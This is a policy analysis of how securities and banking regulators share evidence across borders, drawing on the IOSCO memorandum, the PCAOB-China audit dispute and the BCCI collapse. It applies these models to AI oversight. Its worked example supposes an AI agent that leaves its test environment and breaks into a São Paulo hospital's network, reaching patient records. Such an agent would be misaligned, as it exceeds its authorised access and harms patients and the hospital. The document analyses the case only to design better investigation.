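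Regulators also help each other without a memorandum. SEC staff (2004), outlining the agency's enforcement work abroad, described frequent informal cooperation, including with Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. They thought a regulator's legal authority to obtain and provide information mattered more than whether the channel was formal. If the same holds for AI, two authorities with suitable laws could start exchanging records without waiting for a multilateral agreement.

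### Gathering the evidence

The Singaporean regulator can most easily provide material it already has on file. For anything else, it orders the bank or another holder to produce documents. It can also seek answers or a formal statement from anyone involved in the conduct, even indirectly, and from anyone whose information might help with the request.

Under paragraph 9, Singapore's own procedure applies by default. Singaporean officials issue the order and conduct the interview, and the witness has the protections of Singaporean law. A French official may sit in if that law allows it, and may give the Singaporean interviewer specific questions to ask. This is useful because the French know the case better but have no power over the witness. In an AI case, an engineer from the damaged hospital could help draft the questions about what the agent did on the hospital's network, although the MMoU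 has no provision for such outside experts.

The two regulators consult if the request looks likely to fail or to involve a substantial cost. The MMoU does not specify who pays. This could often cause disputes in AI cases, because the logs of a large test may run to millions of lines and require the developer's engineers to interpret them.

The two regulators may also disagree about what a term means. Under paragraph 12, the requesting country's legal definition applies unless using it would require the other regulator to exceed its legal powers. French law would therefore define insider dealing in the trader's case. An AI agreement with the same rule would let Brazil use its own definition of a serious incident, unless that required the home authority to exceed its powers under American law.

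If Singapore refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees, the French must keep the records confidential and use them only for permitted purposes.

### When a court or another agency has to act

A regulator that relies on a court or another agency to compel evidence must meet four tests in IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Frequently Asked Questions*: speed, certainty, confidentiality and limited recourse. The speed test does not specify a number of days. If a French regulator asked its Singaporean counterpart for a trader's bank records, the certainty test would bar a Singaporean judge from withholding them on the grounds that the French case looked weak. The confidentiality test would bar the court from listing the application publicly, because the listing would warn the trader before the bank handed over the records. The limited recourse test rules out multiple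 legal challenges but seems to allow one.

Courts can become involved even when the regulator has all the powers it needs. The MMoU gives private parties no right to challenge a request, but because it is non-binding, it cannot remove their rights under domestic law. A British case from 2009 shows how much those rights can matter.

#### The Amro case

In April 2006, the SEC sued an investment adviser, a broker-dealer and several of the broker's staff in New York, alleging that they had fraudulently traded shares in the company Sedona between 1999 and 2002. According to WilmerHale's *Recent Developments in Securities Enforcement Investigations*, the SEC asked for help from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's main financial regulator, about a month before its deadline for gathering evidence.

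The SEC emailed the request on a Friday, under both the MMoU and a 1991 bilateral memorandum. The appeal judgment, The National Archives' *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA*, describes its contents. The SEC had learned during the lawsuit that Goodman Jones, a London accounting firm, held relevant records. The SEC believed that Rhino, an investment adviser, had driven down Sedona's share price by short selling (selling borrowed shares), and that this benefited Rhino's clients, including the companies Amro and Creon.

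The FSA agreed to help and took steps to compel the accountants to produce the records. Amro and Creon went to court and won at first, Compliance Week reports, because the SEC had not accused either company of wrongdoing and had asked for too much. The judge also criticised the FSA for not checking whether it needed so many documents. The request covered about a decade of records, and the court called it "exceedingly wide" when it quashed the order in August 2009, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *British Appeals Court Authorizes FSA to Compel Production*.

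The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 24 February 2010. According to Hamilton (2010), the court ruled that the FSA did not have to second-guess the SEC about American law or about whether it genuinely needed the documents, and that English courts should not examine how useful the documents would be in New York. WilmerHale's *The FSA and Requests for Assistance from Overseas Regulators* concluded that the judgment left very little scope for challenging the FSA's help to foreign regulators.

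The ruling is a strong version of the certainty test, but the case moved too slowly. The SEC had about a month left when it wrote to London, and six months passed between the two judgments alone.

The lower court's concern about breadth would be more serious for AI. The accountant's papers covered a decade but only a few clients, whereas the logs of a widely used AI agent could include the private messages and source code of thousands of uninvolved customers. If courts defer to the requesting authority, as the Court of Appeal did, that authority has to keep its requests narrow. An AI agreement might need explicit limits on the period and accounts a request can cover. This is an inference, as the MMoU has only a field for the period.

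#### What foreign evidence has contributed

The Amro judgment decided only whether the SEC could have the accountants' papers. The SEC's 2004 case over InVision Technologies, which closely resembles that of the Paris trader, is a better example of the help that regulators get from abroad. On 15 March 2004, General Electric and InVision announced that General Electric would buy InVision for about $900 million. In the days just before, somebody had bought InVision call options, which gain value when the share price rises.

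The SEC did not know who the buyers were, so it sued "one or more unknown purchasers". By 2 April, a New York court had issued an injunction that kept about $2.7 million in their accounts frozen. The SEC worked on the case with the British and Italian regulators, and SEC staff cite it as an example of how significant foreign cooperation is to the agency's enforcement. They also say that the agency has brought a growing number of cases based on information from foreign regulators. Their account doesn't separate what the British and Italian regulators found from what the SEC found, or identify which agreement the regulators used, so it is only moderate evidence for the value of a formal request.

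### How often regulators use the MMoU

Use of the MMoU has grown more than a hundredfold since 2003. Signatories made 56 exchanges that year and 526 in 2006, according to IOSCO (2022). The annual figure had passed 1,600 by 2010, as Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU Ten Years of Enhancing Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation* reports, and reached 5,532 in 2021. IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024* gives 6,359 for 2024 and about 63,000 since the MMoU began. The 2024 figure averages roughly one exchange a week for each of the 130 signatories at the end of that year, though some regulators use the agreement far more than others.

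Neither IOSCO's *2026 Work Program* (2026), published in February, nor the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a figure for 2025.

Some of this growth probably reflects requests that regulators used to send through other channels, so it overstates how much more they now help each other. In its 2003 fiscal year, the SEC alone made 309 requests to foreign regulators and answered 344, through all channels. Only 56 exchanges were recorded under the MMoU in 2003, when few regulators had signed it.

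The totals also don't show how long replies took, how many requests failed, or whether the information was useful. One exchange might provide a single name and another ten thousand pages. IOSCO's 2022 release calls the 2021 total "requests" in one place and "exchanges" in another, so it is unclear whether the count includes requests that a regulator refused.

In 2024, the IOSCO group that screens applicants wrote guidance on sharing information effectively and on time. This suggests that some replies had been slow, but it doesn't show how many.

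AI authorities could avoid this gap by also recording, from the start, the dates of each request and reply, whether the requesting authority got all, part or none of what it asked for, and whether it used the material.

### Investigations rather than routine oversight

The MMoU's main limit is that it serves investigations. IOSCO's *Principles Regarding Cross-Border Supervisory Cooperation* (2010) explains that enforcement agreements, including the MMoU, usually require the requesting authority to be investigating a suspected breach of its own securities rules. They typically don't cover information for general oversight when nobody suspects a breach.

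IOSCO published those principles, with a sample memorandum, to help regulators make separate arrangements for supervision. A regulator requesting information under one of these arrangements gives a supervisory reason instead of citing a suspected breach. If the information turns out to be evidence of misconduct, the regulator has to follow an agreed process, such as getting the other regulator's consent, before using it for enforcement. IOSCO warned that without such cooperation, a regulator might have to require foreign firms to keep all their critical operations in its jurisdiction. A country that could not get AI logs from abroad might similarly require developers to store them locally.

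The crypto-asset industry has already tested the limits of the MMoU. Crypto-asset firms are a closer parallel to AI developers than stockbrokers are, because they serve customers around the world, often remotely, and countries disagree about whether their products count as securities. In a review by IOSCO (2025) of 20 jurisdictions, all MMoU signatories, only seven reported sending requests about crypto in the previous two years under the MMoU, the EMMoU or a bilateral agreement. The jurisdictions averaged one or two requests a year.

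Most of these requests concerned market abuse, and a few helped regulators decide whether to license a firm. The reviewers found no sign that regulators were sharing information for day-to-day supervision. Some regulators had refused to help because they had no authority over crypto firms, or over the relevant part of a firm's business. The newness of the rules partly explains the low numbers, and most jurisdictions reported no difficulty using the MMoU. Still, signing a broad agreement did not produce much cooperation where regulation was missing or inconsistent.

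AI authorities would probably have the same problem. A host authority would often ask routine questions, such as how well a developer protects its models from theft or what it tests before a release. An agreement copied from the MMoU would not normally cover these questions, and a home authority without powers over AI developers could not answer them anyway.

IOSCO members in the Asia-Pacific region have a separate supervisory memorandum that does cover licensing, continuing oversight and on-site visits. The 2025 review suggests that IOSCO's wider membership might consider a similar one. The Asia-Pacific memorandum may be the better starting point for questions about AI that don't follow an incident.

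### A worked request for AI logs

The following hypothetical case assumes that the United States has a home authority able to compel records on Brazil's behalf. The United States had no such authority at the end of 2026.

A San Francisco developer is testing an AI agent when, on day 0, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in São Paulo. The hospital notices at once and tells the Brazilian authority. The Brazilian authority needs 10 days to draft its request, and the home authority needs another 25 to obtain a domestic order and serve it on the developer. The order arrives on day 35, but the developer deletes each log 30 days after recording it, so the logs of the break-in are already gone.

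| Day | Without a preservation order | With a preservation order on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent breaks in, and the developer's systems log its actions | The same |
| 1 | Brazil begins drafting | Brazil telephones the home authority, which orders the developer to stop deleting the relevant logs; Brazil begins drafting |
| 10 | The home authority receives the written request | The same |
| 30 | The developer deletes the logs of the break-in | The developer keeps the logs |
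| 35 | The order arrives, but the developer has nothing from before day 5 | The order arrives, and the developer hands over logs going back about four weeks before the break-in |

The evidence can disappear without anyone acting in bad faith if the developer follows its normal deletion schedule while both authorities work at a reasonable pace.

Faster paperwork would help, but not reliably. If Brazil drafted the request in four days, the order would arrive on day 29, just in time to save the logs of the break-in. By then the developer would have deleted almost everything from before day 0, including records of any earlier attempts to get into the hospital. A legal challenge like the one in the Amro case would take much longer than the one remaining day, so the break-in logs would be lost too. If a preservation order were already in place, the same challenge would delay the Brazilian investigation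 without destroying its evidence.

The order still depends on somebody noticing the incident. If the hospital discovered the break-in on day 20, an order the next day would save the important logs, but by day 40 they would be gone. Some of the organisations affected by the real break-ins of summer 2026 never noticed them, so preservation orders would have to supplement a minimum retention period rather than replace it.

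Brazil could make the telephone call under the MMoU's rule for urgent requests. However, the MMoU does not list preserving records as a form of help. Securities regulators need this less because brokers must already keep their records for years. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime provides a model from criminal investigation, allowing one country to ask another to preserve computer data before formally requesting it.

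An AI agreement could adopt the same two steps. The home authority might accept a short preservation request with little checking, since the developer would not yet have to disclose anything. The preservation order should name the model, the test and the dates, so the developer doesn't have to keep every customer's logs. It should also cover cloud companies and outside testers, which may delete their copies sooner.

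#### Filling in the form

The table applies the fields of the MMoU's form to the São Paulo case. "None" marks a field that has no AI equivalent.

| Field | Entry for the hypothetical case | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and people involved, and whether the requesting authority regulates them | The developer, which Brazil does not supervise; the hospital | Yes |
| Type of scheme | An agent left its test environment and entered an outside network | Partial: countries define AI incidents differently |
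| Location of investors | Left blank; the hospital and its patients are in São Paulo | **None** |
| Location of affected markets, and whether the requesting authority regulates them | Left blank; the agent affected the hospital's network | **None** |
| Timeframe of the suspected misconduct | Three days before the break-in to day 0 | Yes |
| Nature of the suspected misconduct | Unauthorised access to patient records; poor isolation of a test | Yes |
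| Location of assets | Left blank; servers may hold copied patient records | **None** |
| Chronology | The hospital's security alerts in order | Yes |
| How the information will help | It will show whether the agent copied records and which safeguards were on | Yes |
| Uses beyond those the memorandum allows | Left blank | **None**: no AI memorandum defines the permitted uses |
| Information needed | The agent's instructions, commands and network connections, including blocked attempts; the model version | Partial: AI has no standard documents like trade confirmations |
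| Period for the documents | Fourteen days before the break-in to day 1 | Yes |
| Details for finding the documents | The hospital's network addresses and the times of the connections | Yes, in place of account numbers |
| People to give statements | The engineer who ran the test, name unknown | Yes |
| Sources of information | The developer, its cloud provider and any outside tester | Yes |
| Preferred form | Original machine-readable files with their timestamps | Yes |
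| Wish to take part in an interview | Yes, one Brazilian official | Yes |
| Special precautions | Do not reveal the weakness the agent used to enter the hospital | Yes |
| Previous requests | Preservation request by telephone on day 1 | Yes |
| Laws that someone may have broken | Brazilian laws on data protection and computer intrusion | **None**: no agreed list says which AI laws a request may cover |
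| Responsibility for enforcing those laws | The data-protection authority and criminal prosecutors | Partial: several agencies may share the work |
| Desired time for a reply | Day 35 | Yes |
| Method of transmission | Encrypted file transfer | Yes |
| Contact details | A named official in Brasília | Yes |
| Other relevant information | The hospital will share its own network records | Yes |

In an AI form, it would be easy to replace the fields for investors, markets and assets with fields for where the victims are, which systems the agent reached and where any stolen data might be.

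The fields for laws and permitted uses would take more work, because they depend on matters that MMoU signatories settled before anyone sent a request. The form assumes that the requesting authority can name a law that someone has broken. Brazil can cite its data-protection law here because the agent reached patient records. If the agent had only probed the hospital's network and failed to get in, Brazilian officials might still want to know why it had escaped from its test, but they could struggle to name a law that anyone had broken.

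## Admitting members and dealing with those that refuse

The São Paulo example assumed that an American authority would have the legal power to help. Securities regulators don't have to assume this about each other, because IOSCO checks an applicant's laws before letting it sign the MMoU. IOSCO also puts pressure on members that don't sign, and it can expel a signatory that stops cooperating. The MMoU isn't legally binding, so much of its force comes from these measures.

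### How IOSCO screens applicants

Any government regulator that is an ordinary or associate member of IOSCO can apply. The applicant answers nine questions about its powers, cites the law behind each answer, and attaches copies of the laws in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese. IOSCO's *MoU FAQS* warns applicants that the reviewers are not experts in their legislation, so a vague answer will bring more questions. Applications take several months on average.

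One of seven verification teams checks the answers. Its members come from other countries' regulators and have experience in enforcement and in sharing information across borders. If a member has a conflict of interest, another team takes over. The team shows the applicant a draft of its report, then sends the report to a larger Screening Group, which makes a recommendation. The chairs of three IOSCO bodies make the final decision, and a rejected applicant can appeal to IOSCO's Board.

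The reviewers check only whether the law grants the regulator the necessary powers, not whether it has enough staff to use them or answers letters promptly. A regulator with a good statute but only two investigators could therefore pass.

A regulator whose application fails learns exactly which provisions of the MMoU it cannot meet. If it promises in writing to seek the powers it lacks, IOSCO can add it to a waiting list known as Appendix B. The regulator decides whether its name appears on the public version of the list. It applies again once its parliament has changed the law.

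A regulator can show its parliament the finding, which is a judgment by foreign peers that a particular law falls short. The Screening Group will also review draft legislation on request, which could keep a parliament from passing an amendment that doesn't solve the problem. DerivSource reports that South Korea and Uruguay became full signatories after fixing gaps in their powers. Peru was on an older copy of IOSCO's list and had signed the stronger EMMoU by 2022. These countries might have changed their laws anyway, but they show that a regulator whose application fails can still join later.

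### From eight signatories to 131

The MMoU had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. At the end of 2024, 130 of the 157 eligible members had signed. IOSCO counted seven ordinary members that had not, six of them on Appendix B, although its figures for ordinary members do not quite add up. In February 2026, IOSCO counted 131 signatories. In May, Mondo Visione reported that Belize was the latest to sign, but gave no new total.

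A multilateral agreement saves a great deal of negotiation. Connecting every pair of *n* regulators would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral agreements, or 8,515 for 131 regulators. Under a multilateral agreement, a new signatory is connected to all the others at once. Some regulators built networks of bilateral agreements before 2002, and these proved cumbersome. The saving would be smaller for AI at first, because twelve authorities would need only 66 bilateral agreements. Those authorities would gain more from a common standard and a shared check on who meets it than from the reduced negotiation.

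#### Pressure on members that stayed outside

IOSCO increased the pressure in stages. In 2005 it required new ordinary members to sign. In 2010 it asked the existing members on Appendix B to apply for full status by 1 January 2013, and after the deadline it published a list of those that had not signed.

By September 2013, 97 members had signed and 28 had not. IOSCO (2013) then set dates for taking away the influence of the remaining members:

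| Date | Consequence for a member that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | It could no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO would ask it to give up any leadership post it held |
| 30 June 2014 | It lost its place on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | It lost its vote |

IOSCO (2014) extended the exclusion to all other Board committees and task forces from October 2014. By then there were 103 signatories, and 23 members were still outside. The gain was modest, and some of the new signatories were probably already changing their laws. In January 2014, Mondo Visione reported that 20 of the 25 members then outside were on Appendix B, so most of the regulators that IOSCO was penalising wanted to join and were waiting for new legislation. The penalties may have helped them explain at home why the legislation was urgent.

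Some countries went further and restricted access to their markets. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* reports that India required foreigners who wanted to buy Indian shares or mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the MMoU or a bilateral agreement with India's regulator. Hong Kong expected an overseas company seeking a listing to come from a place that offered reasonable regulatory cooperation. IOSCO also suggested that its members take precautions when authorising firms linked to countries outside the agreement.

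#### Signatories that stop cooperating

A regulator can also pass the screening and later become unhelpful, or lose a power when its parliament changes the law. Another signatory can then raise the matter with the Monitoring Group, to which all signatories belong. The possible responses, set out in IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), become steadily more severe:

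1. a period of time in which to comply
2. a full review by other regulators
3. public notice of non-compliance
4. suspension
5. termination.

The three chairs who decide on applications also decide these cases, and the signatory can ask for a hearing and appeal to the Board. Signatories may leave with 30 days' notice, but they must keep protecting the information they have received.

For more than twenty years this process had no fixed timetable. In May 2024 IOSCO's Board approved a Compliance Handbook, which took effect that October. It added time limits and a Compliance Triage Group that makes the first decision on each case. IOSCO's account of the handbook gives no figures for past suspensions or terminations, so it is hard to judge how seriously signatories take the threat of either.

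#### Why fewer regulators have signed the EMMoU

The EMMoU opened for applications in 2017 and had 30 signatories by May 2025, after Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined (Securities Commission Malaysia, *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*, 2025). Growth was so slow that IOSCO set up a working group to find out why. IOSCO credits the group's work with a recent rise in applications.

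One reason may be that IOSCO set no deadline for the EMMoU, does not penalise regulators that stay out, and keeps no waiting list for it. The additional powers the EMMoU requires are also harder to get through a parliament, and a regulator that already belongs to the MMoU gains less by signing. The comparison with the MMoU therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, but it suggests that encouragement alone works slowly.

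IOSCO could not easily have added the new powers to the MMoU itself, because amending it requires a unanimous recommendation from the signatories. An AI agreement with the same rule would soon be out of date. Its members could avoid this by putting the list of required records in an annex that a large majority could change, though this is an inference from IOSCO's experience.

### When a signatory may refuse

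Paragraph 6(e) of the MMoU gives four grounds for refusing a request. The first is that helping would break the requested authority's own law. The second is that the requested authority's country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has already punished them on the same charges. This ground doesn't apply if the requesting authority shows that it seeks a different kind of penalty. The third is that the request doesn't follow the MMoU's rules.

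The fourth ground for refusal is "public interest or essential national interest". The MMoU defines neither term, and no court or panel decides whether a refusal was justified. The refusing authority must give its reasons and consult the authority that made the request. Repeated refusals might count as a change in its willingness to cooperate and so trigger the compliance process, but a single refusal probably would not.

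This exception would matter far more for AI. Governments rarely have a national interest in one trader's account, but they increasingly treat the abilities and security of frontier models as matters of national security. An American authority could use the exception to refuse almost any request about an unreleased model. An AI agreement could require a senior official to sign each refusal and the authority to hand over the parts of the file that are not sensitive. It could also require publication of the number of refusals by each country. These points are inferences, and none of the measures would force a government to disclose information it was determined to withhold.

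#### Blocking laws

Signatories also declare in paragraph 6(b) that no domestic secrecy or blocking law should prevent them from collecting the required information or sending it abroad. Applicants must identify any such laws in the questionnaire. This limits the first ground for refusal, since a country cannot sign in good faith and then rely on a bank-secrecy law it already had. If it passes a blocking law later, the other signatories can treat that as a change in its ability to cooperate.

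Data-protection law can unintentionally create a similar obstacle. European regulators needed a separate arrangement in 2019 to keep sending personal data to regulators outside the European Economic Area, and 63 IOSCO members had signed it by the end of 2024. The logs of an AI agent often contain names, emails and medical details, so AI authorities would probably need a similar arrangement from the start.

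### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The best test of what happens when a large country refuses access took place outside the MMoU and involved the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It inspects accounting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and its inspectors read the firms' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what evidence they relied on.

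For years the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not properly inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. China's securities regulator had signed IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of understanding (MMoU) in 2007, but that agreement covers requests about suspected breaches, not routine inspections.

Several Chinese laws restricted inspections by foreign regulators. Rules from 2009 required the audit papers of companies listed abroad to stay in China and Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection. The law on state secrets could cover the files of state-owned companies. Article 177 of the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and barred anyone from sending securities documents abroad without official permission.

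American regulators first put pressure on the auditors. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding papers, and the firms replied that Chinese law forbade them to comply. Four settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. The PCAOB signed a memorandum on enforcement with Chinese authorities in 2013, but still did not get the access it needed. According to PCAOB (2021), the Chinese authorities insisted that access required a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented such agreements from being concluded or fully carried out.

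#### The threat of delisting

Congress changed the incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was blocking its inspections, the SEC would have to ban trading in companies that used the affected auditors. Before any ban, the companies had to make disclosures in their annual reports.

The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021. It covered 15 accounting firms that had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total. The Chinese securities regulator began helping with American document requests in April 2022, and on 26 August the two sides signed an agreement. It had to meet three conditions, which PCAOB (2022) describes:

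- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep its word. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose the kinds of files that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. They also asked for two batches of documents on separate dates to see whether both would arrive on time, and both did. The Chinese authorities redacted nothing and arranged all the interviews.

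On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier finding, which reset the countdown to a trading ban. Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, stressed that the decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits, in which inspectors had found numerous deficiencies. Later that month Congress shortened the countdown from three years to two.

#### What has happened since

This access has led to some enforcement. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong accounting firm and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

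American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched an inspection in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) called it the first visit to the mainland by a head of the agency. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement, which was still in force.

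#### How much credit the threat deserves

The PCAOB credits the 2020 Act for its access. It has an interest in praising the law that strengthened it, but the timing supports the claim. Years of negotiation, a court case and a memorandum had failed to secure access, but China agreed to it within nine months of the first formal finding.

The threat had some unusual advantages. The law required the ban once its conditions were met, so Chinese officials could not expect the SEC to back down under pressure. China also knew exactly what it had to do to avoid the ban. It could tolerate giving way, too, because most of the papers concerned ordinary commercial accounts.

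Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, instead announced that they would delist from New York. A threat to close a market can therefore fail to influence the companies with the most sensitive files. The threat also has to remain credible, since access granted under pressure can be withdrawn.

### Which AI authorities could pass a screening

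No AI body has a questionnaire like IOSCO's. The version below adapts the first seven of IOSCO's nine questions and omits the last two, which cover how recipients use and protect information. It is an inference from the MMoU and the laws in force in December 2026.

| What the MMoU questionnaire covers | Version for AI | Closest to passing |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Can you make a developer, cloud company or outside tester hand over agent logs and test results? | The European Commission, for developers with models on the EU market |
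| Statements | Can you question the engineers involved? | The FTC, in cases of deception or unfair practices |
| Sharing with foreign authorities | Can you send this material to an AI authority abroad? | The FTC, in the same kinds of case |
| Subjects covered | Can you do so for every kind of harm on an agreed list? | Nobody |
| Independent interest | Can you help if you have no case of your own? | The FTC, within limits |
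| Record-keeping | Must developers keep logs and test results for a fixed period? | Nobody, for internal tests of frontier models |
| Blocking laws | Does any law stop you from sending the material? | Varies; China's Data Security Law would be a clear obstacle |

No authority could pass every question today, so an AI agreement might begin with a waiting list and no full signatories. The list could still be useful, because legislators are writing AI laws now and could ask reviewers to check their drafts. If the agreement had no waiting list, like the EMMoU, authorities just short of passing would have less reason to apply.

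An AI authority might have the right to demand logs but nobody able to read them, so reviewing statutes would not be enough. Before admitting an authority, its peers could also run a practical test based on the PCAOB's nine-week trial. They could request the logs of a harmless staged incident and check whether complete records arrived on time.

### What might bring in the United States and China

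IOSCO's penalties worked on regulators that valued their votes and committee seats. No AI body yet has seats that the American or Chinese government would greatly miss, so pressure would have to come mainly from threats to restrict market access. The following is inference, since no country has used such a threat to obtain cooperation between AI authorities.

In the audit dispute, the United States had the market and China had the records. Those positions would be partly reversed for frontier AI, because the United States has most developers' records, while the EU, India, Japan and Brazil have markets that American companies want.

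A large market such as the EU could copy the structure of the 2020 Act by publishing a test of cooperation and giving each developer's home country three years to pass it. After that, developers from countries that failed could not offer new models in the EU. American developers would then have a strong reason to ask Congress for an authority that could answer foreign requests.

The threat would be less convincing than the American one. Investors who can no longer buy one Chinese share can buy another, but European hospitals and banks that depend on an American model might not find an equal replacement. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The EU can already demand records directly from developers with models on its market, so it has less reason to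 start a trade dispute to help Brazil obtain them.

Milder conditions, closer to the Indian and Hong Kong rules, seem more realistic. A host country could let developers from uncooperative countries operate if they kept copies of important logs with an independent custodian. It could also award government contracts only to developers whose home authority cooperates. If several countries set the same conditions, they would have more influence than Brazil alone, and developers would find the rules easier to follow.

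Market pressure on China is limited for a different reason, which is that many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Another country could exclude a Chinese company's apps and cloud services, but it could not recall the copies.

The audit agreement shows that China will open files it once treated as off limits if the category is narrow and refusing has serious consequences. An AI equivalent might cover only the logs of agents that had broken into foreign systems. The United States and China would also each want information from the other, so they could trade access in a way that Brazil and the United States could not. Both would probably still refuse requests about their most capable unreleased models.

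### Whether a group without one of them is worth having

A group without China would still be valuable if it included the United States, because the home authorities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be members. Members could also test Chinese models whose weights are public, but they would not get the developers' training records or internal incident logs. That could be a serious gap after an accident at a Chinese developer.

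Losing the United States would do more damage. The remaining members could share what each had collected as a host authority, and the EU's files could be especially useful to countries with weaker powers. But if the EU's exemption for research and testing covered an incident inside an American laboratory, perhaps none of them could compel disclosure of the logs.

Even so, the MMoU began with eight signatories, and a small group of countries could agree, without waiting for the United States, on a form for requests, a minimum period for keeping logs and a screening procedure.

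## Dividing responsibility between home and host countries

Regulators that have agreed to share information still have to decide which of them supervises a company day to day. Bank supervisors have had written guidelines on this since 1975 and have revised them several times, usually after a bank got into trouble in a way the guidelines didn't cover.

Nobody has written such guidelines for AI. AI authorities could not simply copy the banking ones, which assume that a foreign company has an office in the host country. Many people use models from developers with no office in their country.

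### The 1975 Concordat

When Herstatt collapsed in 1974, lending between banks in New York stopped, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*. The Basel Committee finished the Concordat, a paper of a few pages, in September 1975 and kept it private until March 1981. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981) includes a copy.

The Committee wanted to ensure that no bank's foreign operation escaped supervision, and it divided the work according to the operation's legal form. A branch is legally part of the parent bank. A subsidiary is a separate host-country company that the parent owns or controls.

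The difference between a branch and a subsidiary matters a great deal to the host authority, though savers may not notice which one they are dealing with. A branch's debts are the parent's debts, so if the parent fails, the branch fails with it. A subsidiary has its own capital and accounts, and the host authority can supervise it much as it would a domestic bank.

The Concordat also treated solvency and liquidity separately. A bank is solvent if it owns more than it owes, and liquid if it has enough cash to meet withdrawals. A solvent bank can still run out of cash if its money is tied up in long-term mortgages.

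| | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency, 1975 | Home authority | Mainly the host authority |
| Solvency, since 1983 | Mainly the home authority | Both authorities |
| Liquidity | Mainly the host authority | Mainly the host authority |

The host authority was responsible for supervising liquidity because only a local supervisor could monitor it continuously. The Committee admitted that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every situation.

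A home authority also needed a way to see a bank's foreign books. It could get copies of the reports the bank gave the host authority, send its own inspectors, or ask the host authority to inspect on its behalf. Bank-secrecy laws often prevented the host authority from passing anything on, and many of the Committee's members wanted those laws changed.

### Consolidated supervision

The Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982 after borrowing heavily through a Luxembourg holding company that neither country's bank supervisors oversaw. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the original Concordat and addressed this kind of gap. If a bank owned a holding company that nobody could supervise adequately, the home authority was not to let the bank operate it.

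The main addition was consolidated supervision, in which the home authority examines a group's worldwide business as a whole. Suppose a bank with $800 million of capital lends $300 million to a shipping company from its head office, and its subsidiaries in two other countries each lend the same company $300 million. Each host authority sees one large loan. Only an authority that adds up all three loans can see that the shipping company's failure could wipe out the group's capital.

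Under the 1983 text, each authority was also to check on the other. A home authority that found a host's supervision inadequate was to extend its own supervision as far as it could, or discourage the bank from continuing to operate in the host country. A host authority with doubts about the home authority could discourage the bank from operating, forbid it from doing so if the law allowed, or set conditions on its operations.

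### BCCI: a bank with no real home

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in more than 60 countries before regulators closed it in July 1991 over a large-scale fraud. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg, the other main bank was registered in the Cayman Islands, and its executives worked in London. Until 1987, BCCI split its accounts between two auditors, so neither saw the whole group.

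*The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate's 1992 report on the affair, shows how little each authority could or would do. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. Luxembourg's regulator knew it could not supervise a group with 98 per cent of its activities outside Luxembourg, and it had no right to obtain BCCI's records in Britain. In 1985 it suggested that the Bank of England require BCCI to set up a separate British company, which would have made the Bank the lead regulator.

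The Bank of England discouraged the idea. One of its executive directors later explained, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December its examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices. One of them concluded that the real head office occupied six floors of a building in Leadenhall Street, and that the Bank was in effect BCCI's main supervisor. The examiner proposed giving BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its central staff out of those offices.

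Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college. According to Hansard (1991), the British parliamentary record, supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland first met in spring 1988, once BCCI had a single auditor. They saw that BCCI had lent huge sums to a few borrowers, but did not demand a timetable for reducing the loans. When they considered inviting other supervisors, perhaps including the Americans, a senior BCCI executive objected that the college would become unmanageable. Some of the loans financed BCCI's secret purchase of an American bank, which the Federal Reserve would have recognised as a serious violation.

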